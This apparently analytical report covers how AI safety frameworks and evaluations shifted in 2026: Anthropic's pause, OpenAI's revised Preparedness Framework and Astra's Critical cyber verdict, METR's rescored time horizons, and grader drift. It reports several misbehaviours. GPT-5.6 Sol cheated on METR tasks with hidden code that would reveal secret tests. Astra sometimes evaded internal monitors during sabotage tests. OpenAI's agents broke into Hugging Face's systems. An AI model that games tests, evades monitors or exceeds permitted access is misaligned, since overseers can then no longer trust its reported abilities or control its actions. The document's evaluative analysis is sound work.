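On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as the second part of a September essay that called for a slowdown. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough.

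Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security projects. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that the company had delayed full internal use of one frontier model. Anthropic would not use any model that advances the frontier for research on future models until 14 days after training it. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay in training.

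In this pause, Anthropic held back a model because its safeguards were not ready, as it had promised to do in 2023. But that promise no longer existed, and the rules that replaced it did not require a pause because Anthropic had not declared any model "highly capable". The company used the freedom to pause that it had stated in version 3.1. Amodei still opposed a full stop. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

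The pause is evidence against the prediction that Anthropic would do nothing that interfered with its business. The company had gone public on 19 November, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the delays "costly". A company that wanted to abandon safety measures for commercial reasons would have been unlikely to pause releases that month.

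Critics of the 14-day wait thought it far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the company to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows down slightly when he ought to stop. He supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and the most dangerous systems, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei called the wait a "first small step" and proposed a law that would extend it to between 60 and 90 days.

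A voluntary pause also has different conditions for ending. Under the old promise, Anthropic could resume only once it had the safeguards the policy required for that level of capability, and an outsider could compare those safeguards with the published standard. The voluntary training delay, by contrast, will last beyond January if Anthropic is not satisfied with its own progress on safety and security.

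## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and April 2025, while Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy. In 2026, without revising the 2025 text, OpenAI lowered the amount of evidence it needs to treat a model as dangerous and put strict new controls on its own research. The 2025 text also allows OpenAI to require weaker safeguards in response to a competitor's actions.

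### What the 2025 revision changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act autonomously. OpenAI would grade each model low, medium, high or critical on every risk, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. OpenAI (2025) restated the limit on development in February 2025.

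Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these rules. It keeps only two levels. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical one creates a danger without precedent. These are some of the main changes:

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, cyberattacks | Can exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Can do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stricter |
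| High cyber model in wide use inside OpenAI | Needs protection against theft | Also needs safeguards against harmful actions of its own | Stricter |
| High, biology | Helps an expert create a new threat, or a person with basic training create a known one | Only the second | Looser |
| Model that helps anyone at all create a known biological threat | Critical | High | Looser |
| Model that can survive and copy itself unaided | Critical | Studied, but with no threshold | Looser |
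| Persuasion | Has High and Critical levels | Not included | Looser |

OpenAI moved self-copying to a list of "research categories" because it thought the threat was not yet understood well enough. Anthropic had also relaxed its rule on self-copying six months earlier.

The Critical threshold for AI research rose. In 2023 a model was Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. The 2025 version requires a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a fivefold acceleration. OpenAI's example is achieving in four weeks an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, at a pace that can be sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold in 2026 was a twofold acceleration.

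OpenAI's biology criterion now measures how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021, which guards against drift. Without a fixed date, OpenAI would compare each new model with an internet already full of capable AI, and the model's contribution would look smaller.

OpenAI said it dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they played no operational role. That explanation is odd because "medium" had been the highest grade at which it could release a model, though "below High" would have described the same limit. OpenAI made a larger change to how it checks safeguards. In 2023 OpenAI planned to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. Under the 2025 rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and company leaders make the final decision.

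OpenAI had some reason to call the old method flawed, because a repeated test can show that a model refuses to help, but not that the company would catch and ban an attacker. But the new wording is hard to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to models that misbehave inside the company, but complained that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked. It also argued that "sufficiently minimizing the risk" tells readers very little, because it would be the right standard for any dangerous model.

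### Which version of a model to test

In 2023 OpenAI planned to test both base models and versions trained further for a particular kind of misuse. The 2025 procedure tests a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. The extra training now depends on how much access outsiders will have, such as whether OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights.

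That makes sense for a model that people can use only through OpenAI's servers. But someone who stole the weights could train the model further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary tests miss. A model could therefore score High under the 2023 procedure and below High under the 2025 one, even if the definition of High were the same.

OpenAI also changed when it tests. The old rule required tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. The new rule covers any release with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address, and some powerful agents used only inside the company. It also covers models still in training if forecasts suggest a severe risk. OpenAI noted that reasoning models gain abilities with less additional training than before, which makes a compute trigger less reliable. But outsiders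 could understand a doubling of compute, while the new rule depends on what the Safety Advisory Group considers plausible.

### Persuasion

Under the 2023 framework, a model would be rated High in persuasion if it matched a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported the removal of the persuasion category in its headline.

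OpenAI said the framework was for severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said persuasion did not fit that definition, and that many of the dangers of persuasion needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI would instead address them through its usage rules, including a ban on political campaigning, and through investigations of influence operations.

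This argument is good for a model that writes as well as a newspaper columnist, but much weaker for the old Critical level, which OpenAI described in 2023 as a weapon for controlling nation-states. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking the extreme cases. OpenAI could have made persuasion a research category, as it did with nuclear weapons.

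OpenAI announced the removal, so this was an open change of scope rather than specification drift. But a statement that a model is below High in every category now covers less than it would have in 2023.

The subject partly returned in May 2026, when OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers harmful manipulation, among other risks. According to the document, its definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the Preparedness Framework's, so readers need to check which framework a verdict refers to.

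### The clause about rivals

The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer produces a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, with evidence that they are stronger.

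OpenAI's reason is that a careless release makes the world more dangerous and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. A simple model shows the logic. Suppose 100 attackers try OpenAI's model first, and those who fail turn to an equally capable rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stop a share s of attackers and the rival's stop a share r, the number who succeed is

N = 100 × (1 − s × r)

If the rival stops only 10 percent of attackers, about 90 out of 100 succeed when OpenAI stops 99 percent, and 93 when it stops 70 percent. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the weaker safeguards make little difference, and they might spare many legitimate users from refusals.

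But that holds only while the rival remains careless. If the rival improves and stops 90 percent of attackers, 11 succeed with OpenAI's stronger safeguards and 37 with the weaker ones. The clause would again require OpenAI to do better than the rival, but OpenAI could meet it by stopping 91 percent, and 18 attackers would succeed. OpenAI has not said whether it would repeat its risk assessment when a rival improves.

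*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked the clause to commercial pressure to release models quickly, and noted that critics had already accused OpenAI of lowering its standards. OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold. The promise to remain more protective than the rival is a weak guarantee, because almost any safeguard would satisfy it if the rival had none. If several companies adopted such clauses, each could cite another's lower standards to justify lowering its own. Public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, since outsiders would at least know when to check the safeguards.

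The clause makes the requirement depend on events outside the company. On Monday, a High model might need safeguards that stop 99 percent of attacks. If a rival releases a similar model without protection on Tuesday, stopping 70 percent might be enough for the same OpenAI model by the end of the week, even though the framework's text hasn't changed. Comparing versions of the framework would not reveal the lower requirement, so an auditor would need a dated record of the safeguards OpenAI required for each release.

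Rivals can also affect ordinary decisions, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models as one factor when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not attach the clause's three conditions to this factor, so a careless rival could influence a decision without any announcement. OpenAI's main posts on the 2026 release of its Astra model do not mention either kind of adjustment.

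### Treating a model as High without proof

OpenAI's cybersecurity verdicts show how a standard can become stricter while its definition stays the same. OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for writing software, to be very capable in cybersecurity but below the High threshold, which it expected models to cross soon. It reached the same verdict on GPT-5.2-Codex.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that threshold, but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left out that qualification when he called it "our first model that hits ‘high’ for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

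The 2025 framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence and sets no figure for how confident a company must be when it decides whether a model is High. Suppose the evidence gives a 30 percent chance that a model meets the definition of High. A company that requires 90 percent confidence before it applies the label will call the model below High, while one that applies the label unless it is 90 percent sure the model falls short will treat it as High. Both approaches use the same definition and test results, and both fit the framework's text.

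The precaution made the rules stricter, because OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced abilities, before it had proof that they were necessary. If the model was dangerous, waiting for proof could have done serious harm. OpenAI extended such protections to a general-purpose model the next month, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

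The disadvantage is that the verdicts became harder to compare. GPT-5.3-Codex may have been more capable than GPT-5.2-Codex, or OpenAI may have accepted weaker evidence, or both. The verdict that GPT-5.2-Codex "does not reach High" could mean that OpenAI had ruled out that level, or only that it had not established that the model reached it. OpenAI could make the verdicts comparable by reporting, for each model, whether the evidence shows that the model reached the threshold and whether the evidence rules this out.

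### The first Critical verdict

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was tightening security and pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

In February, "cannot rule out" was enough for OpenAI to apply the full High safeguards. In August, it led to stronger controls and more tests, but not yet to a Critical designation. The difference is understandable, because a Critical designation can require OpenAI to halt development, but it also means that the evidence OpenAI requires may depend on the consequences of the designation.

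OpenAI made the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and combined flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it.

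The definition in both posts matches the April 2025 text almost word for word. The verdict changed between August and September as the evidence improved, which is how a fixed criterion should work. The definition is still open to interpretation. Its first condition requires a model to be able to attack "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI's published examples concern a few browser components and an operating system. A second condition covers new kinds of attack that a model plans and carries out from a general goal. OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra had met, though its plain-language summary follows the first.

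The 2023 wording might have led to a different verdict. Nobody could show that a model can find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", so Astra would probably have had to qualify under the second condition, which is the same in both versions. The 2025 edit was harder on OpenAI because it lowered the level of ability at which the company's strictest rules apply. The change log lists twelve key changes but not this one.

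### Development and release after the verdict

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Its appendix describes safeguards only for High models. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but the link in *Path to Astra* shows that OpenAI judged Astra under the April 2025 version.

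After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new controls, with stronger isolation from the internet and automatic monitoring of what models do. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the work.

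Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on whether these controls count as the required standard. That reading is reasonable, since the controls are specific and some work stopped until it met them. But OpenAI was writing the standard while applying it, so outsiders had no Critical standard published in advance against which to compare its conduct.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted this would also block some legitimate security work. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI added other layers of protection. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra could sometimes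 evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The 2023 rule would have required it to show that Astra's cyber grade with safeguards was medium or lower. OpenAI no longer gives such grades, so outsiders cannot tell whether the old rule would have allowed the release.

### Stricter rules outside the framework

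On 18 August OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework, and that it would "evolve" the document to cover training as well as deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite and noted the computing power needed for the new monitoring, which OpenAI estimated at about 20 percent of that used to run the monitored models.

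OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by 18 November, but it had tightened its rules further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company now trained its most advanced models without live internet access and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the company's standards.

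These rules are stricter than any the 2025 framework sets for a model still in training. But OpenAI announced them in separate posts, so if it later relaxed them, the change might not appear in the framework's change log.

OpenAI keeps a better record of changes to individual tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a dated list of revisions. When OpenAI updated some of its behaviour tests on 22 September, it noted this in the main text and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. It also warned that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and data change over time.

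## METR's time horizons: the same models rescored under new rules

METR, the non-profit that examined Anthropic's internal data, also changes its tests as models improve. In January 2026, it revised its best-known measurement, the time horizon. It reran many of the older models and published both sets of results.

A time horizon measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. People use this measure to judge how fast AI is improving, so revising it can change that judgement even though time horizons have no pass mark.

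### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks are self-contained and mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

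METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of completing it is

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Each model has its own fitted h and β. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

A hypothetical model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its 50 percent horizon is four hours, because the curve crosses 50 percent halfway between the two task lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(1 × 16) = 4. Its 80 percent horizon is only one hour. The gap is even wider for real models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of little more than one hour.

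A four-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work alone. The model usually finishes them faster than a person would. In a note on the measure's limitations, one of its main developers at METR (2026) complained that many people overstate its precision.

### January 2026: a new set of tasks

By the end of 2025 the best models could complete most of METR's tasks, so few tasks were still useful for comparing them. METR (2026) therefore expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 and removing 15, and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It also revised 53 tasks, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. At the same time, METR moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, a widely used package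 from the UK AI Security Institute.

METR rescored 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. These are some of the results, in minutes, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
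| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, a small change compared with the uncertainty in either figure. For this model, the new suite mainly narrowed the uncertainty interval. GPT-5 gained 76 minutes, more than the 44 minutes that had separated it from o3 on the old suite. The models in the table rank in the same order on both suites, but the gaps between them differ. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one.

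The rescoring mostly lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so progress now looked faster. The doubling time for horizons, measured on models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131, though the two figures come from overlapping but not identical sets of models. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend. It considered the new suite better overall and "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated". METR announced this specification drift together with the new results.

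METR also checked how much of the change came from the new software. It ran five models on the old tasks in both the old software, Vivaria, and the new software, Inspect. Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect. So the new tasks appear to have raised its horizon by about 50 minutes while the new software lowered it by about 20, though chance differences between runs may account for part of both figures. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. On the new tasks, the software made almost no difference for the three models METR tested, which included GPT-4o and o3.

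METR did not rescore every old model. Some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and others had never been among the leading models. METR's trend since 2019 therefore combines old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new scores for later models. The doubling time over the whole period is 196 days with or without the new scores, but nobody knows how the earliest models would have done on the new tasks. Another weakness is that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

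METR released the data for both versions, and its online tracker still shows both sets of horizons. This is good practice for any revised test, because readers can see for themselves how much each model's score changed.

### March 2026: a correction to the curve

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in the calculation. METR (2026) explained later that month that the fitting software had subtracted a penalty that grew with β², which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, which overstated the model's horizon. METR reduced the penalty until it had no practical effect, and this cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

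This correction changed only the scoring rule, so METR could apply it to existing results. METR published a chart of every model's horizon before and after the fix, and the date of the fix is in the tracker's update log. But the name "Time Horizon 1.1" didn't change, so a February figure and an April figure with that label can come from different calculations. The 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 in January's table predates the fix. A quoted horizon therefore needs a date as well as a version.

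METR also calculated how other reasonable choices would have changed Opus 4.6's horizon, which was 11 hours 59 minutes after the fix. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Pretending that the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes lowered it to 9 hours, even though this improved the model's record. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and removing them makes it steeper.

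All these values lie inside the confidence interval, which Cotra (2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR thought the choice of tasks created more uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

Because METR publishes its data, outsiders can try their own rules. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, objected that METR counts only the times of people who succeed. If six professionals attempt a task and four give up, the average of the other two makes the task look easier than it is. Accounting for the failures raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so it depends less on these choices than the horizons do. It is still sensitive to which tasks are used, as January's fall from 165 to 131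 days shows. ErnestScribbler also asked METR for data to test whether stronger professionals had taken the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

### June 2026: three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest uncertainty came from how to score cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

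Suppose the imaginary model from earlier solves 20 percent of the 16-hour tasks honestly, cheats on 40 percent and fails the other 40 percent, while its results on one-hour tasks stay at 80 percent. The table shows this model's results under three scoring rules, along with METR's results for Sol under the same rules.

| How cheating counts | Imaginary model's success on 16-hour tasks | Imaginary model's horizon | Sol's horizon | Sol's 95% interval |
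|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 20% | 4 hours | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 33% | 6.3 hours | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 60% | 50 hours | over 270 hours | not reported |

The imaginary model's 50 hours is three times the length of its longest task. Once a model passes more than half of the longest tasks, its success rate never falls to 50 percent, so the horizon depends on extending the curve beyond the data. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the figure of 270 hours for Sol is also an extrapolation. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

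Sol's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest because of a change in how cheating was treated. By comparison, a year of new Claude models brought about a 12-fold increase, from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. The 270 hours should not be taken literally, but even the increase from 11.3 to 71 hours, a factor of more than six, is proportionally larger than the increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5.

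METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The 11.3-hour figure is the best one for comparisons with earlier models, because METR normally scores cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that, by that rule, Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

A comparable figure can still misstate what the model can do. If Sol cheated on a task it could have solved honestly, counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability. Counting it as a success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about a model this strong.

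METR's usual rule also makes the result depend on things other than ability. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change in wording could alter the horizon. The result also depends on how much cheating the testers catch, because any they miss counts as a success. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, and several people review the flagged attempts before the scores are final.

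METR instead based its practical conclusion on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### September 2026: two scores for GPT-6 Astra

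OpenAI's next major model got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, and cheating was not the issue. The test, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. A program called a harness passes each game to the model and determines what the model can remember between moves.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The two scores also come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 98.6 percent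 with the Provider Adapter.

Astra's 62.7 percent with the Standard harness is the figure to compare with earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent with the same harness, so Astra did about eight times as well. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9, which makes the model's improvement look nearly 13-fold because it includes the effect of the new harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the site's own launch coverage had made this comparison.

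OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July, after seeing Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to figure out the game again each time. With the two settings OpenAI uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

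That is a fair argument if the question is what customers can get from the model. But a company whose model had scored well would have had less reason to examine the harness, and if each developer used its own settings, their models would get different help. ARC Prize handled the objection well by keeping the Standard harness for comparisons between companies, adding the Provider Adapter, and now reporting both scores with clear labels.

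### November 2026: longer tasks and human judges

The January 2026 suite soon became too easy as well, and METR's progress report for February (METR, 2026) already described it as nearly saturated. The latest update came on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results for public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

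Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. He gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Measuring progress from the 12-hour time horizon METR gave Opus 4.6 in March would require a score for Opus 4.6 on the new tasks, because the tasks have changed again. January's revision changed GPT-5's time horizon by 55 percent, although the model stayed the same.

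Some of the work in the November update has no automatic test. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful.

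## Human and AI graders whose standards move while the written criteria stay the same

Many AI evaluations now depend on graders, either people or AI models, who decide whether an answer is good enough. When METR's researchers judged AI-designed evaluations by hand, for example, their own idea of a useful design became part of the test. A grader can become stricter or more lenient, or start to interpret a word in the instructions differently, and comparing versions of the written criteria will not reveal the change because the text stays the same.

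### Criteria drift

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study in which nine software practitioners judged whether a language model's answers were acceptable. In the standard task, the model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for each one. For up to 40 minutes, they thought aloud while choosing criteria, marking answers good or bad, and seeing how well the checks agreed with their marks.

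The participants needed criteria to grade answers, but they often discovered those criteria only by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after they met kinds of bad answers they had not expected. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants required the extracted items to be proper nouns and at first marked down any answer with an exception. Once they saw how much the answers varied, they wanted only most of the items to be proper nouns. Another participant said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" and was no longer sure what the rule against hashtags meant after noticing that the model sometimes dropped the hash sign, listing "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike".

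Several people wanted to change earlier grades, but one twice gave an answer a bad grade only to be consistent with previous grades.

Shankar and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing outputs. They doubted that a longer session would have helped, because the participants were adapting their criteria to one model's behaviour. They compared this to courts, which keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive. They may be right, but a study of nine volunteers with one session each can't establish it. The study is good evidence that criteria drift happens, but it does not measure how many verdicts the drift changes. To measure that, researchers need graders to judge something that stays the same.

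### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, each researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a recent paper in their field on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10. The paper's idea was the same in both rounds, but the researchers did not know it would be repeated. Between rounds, the team tuned an AI evaluator to match the first set of scores and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round.

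The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, after the tuning, but the unchanged human idea gained 0.44 points. Subtracting the change in each researcher's score for the human idea leaves a change of −0.16 points for the AI ideas, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

The paper's title claims more than these numbers support. The 0.44-point rise could easily be chance, since its own interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01. It is clearer that individual scores were unstable. The standard error of a single overall score was 1.585 points, so a change between two scores has to exceed

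1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

before anyone can confidently tell it from noise. One repeated idea per person is therefore a shaky basis for correcting that person's other scores. It may also correct too much. Researchers may have liked the human idea better on a second reading because it was familiar, while more than half of the second-round AI ideas were new to them. So the study gives good reason to distrust the gain of 0.29 points, but it does not establish that scientists' standards moved or that the tuning failed.

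The researchers' priorities seemed steadier than their scores. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much originality, clarity and the other qualities counted toward the overall score.

### Voters who became harder to please

Much stronger evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous AI models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They used only pairs of frozen models, meaning dated versions that companies publish as fixed and models whose published weights never change.

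For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes both early and late in the period to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

Voters' preferences between the two answers were more stable. Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If a voter thinks the two answers have qualities qₐ and q_b, and an answer must reach a level r to be acceptable, the voter rejects both when

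max(qₐ, q_b) < r

Suppose two answers deserve 6 and 5 out of 10. A voter with a threshold of 5.5 chooses the first answer, and a voter with a threshold of 6.5 rejects both, though they agree on which is better. In 2024, which accounts for 92 percent of these votes, the rate of "both are bad" rose by about 14 percentage points. Among voters who picked a winner, the stronger model won as often at the end as at the start. Its share had fallen during the first months of the data, but there were few votes then.

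The trend was just as strong, at 1.90 points a month, when Chen and colleagues compared each voter only with themselves, so it probably wasn't caused by enthusiastic early visitors giving way to sceptics. Later arrivals were also harsher from their first recorded vote. A single encounter with a strong model did not make a person's next vote harsher, so voters' standards seem to have risen slowly as they got used to better AI in general. That explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody recorded which other AI systems the voters had used.

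People may also have started to ask harder questions. Adjusting for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty reduced the trend only slightly, to 1.63 points a month, and it was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. The data do not include the prompts' text, so Chen and colleagues could not compare votes on identical questions. They also could not tell whether voters wanted better answers or had learned to spot more flaws in the same answers.

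When tracked separately, 17 of the 18 most frequently judged models appeared to be getting worse. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted it. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, so nearly all of the change was common to all the models. This does not prove that the voters caused it, since harder questions would also have affected every model. Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter check for future studies, in which people judge the same saved answers to the same prompts at different times.

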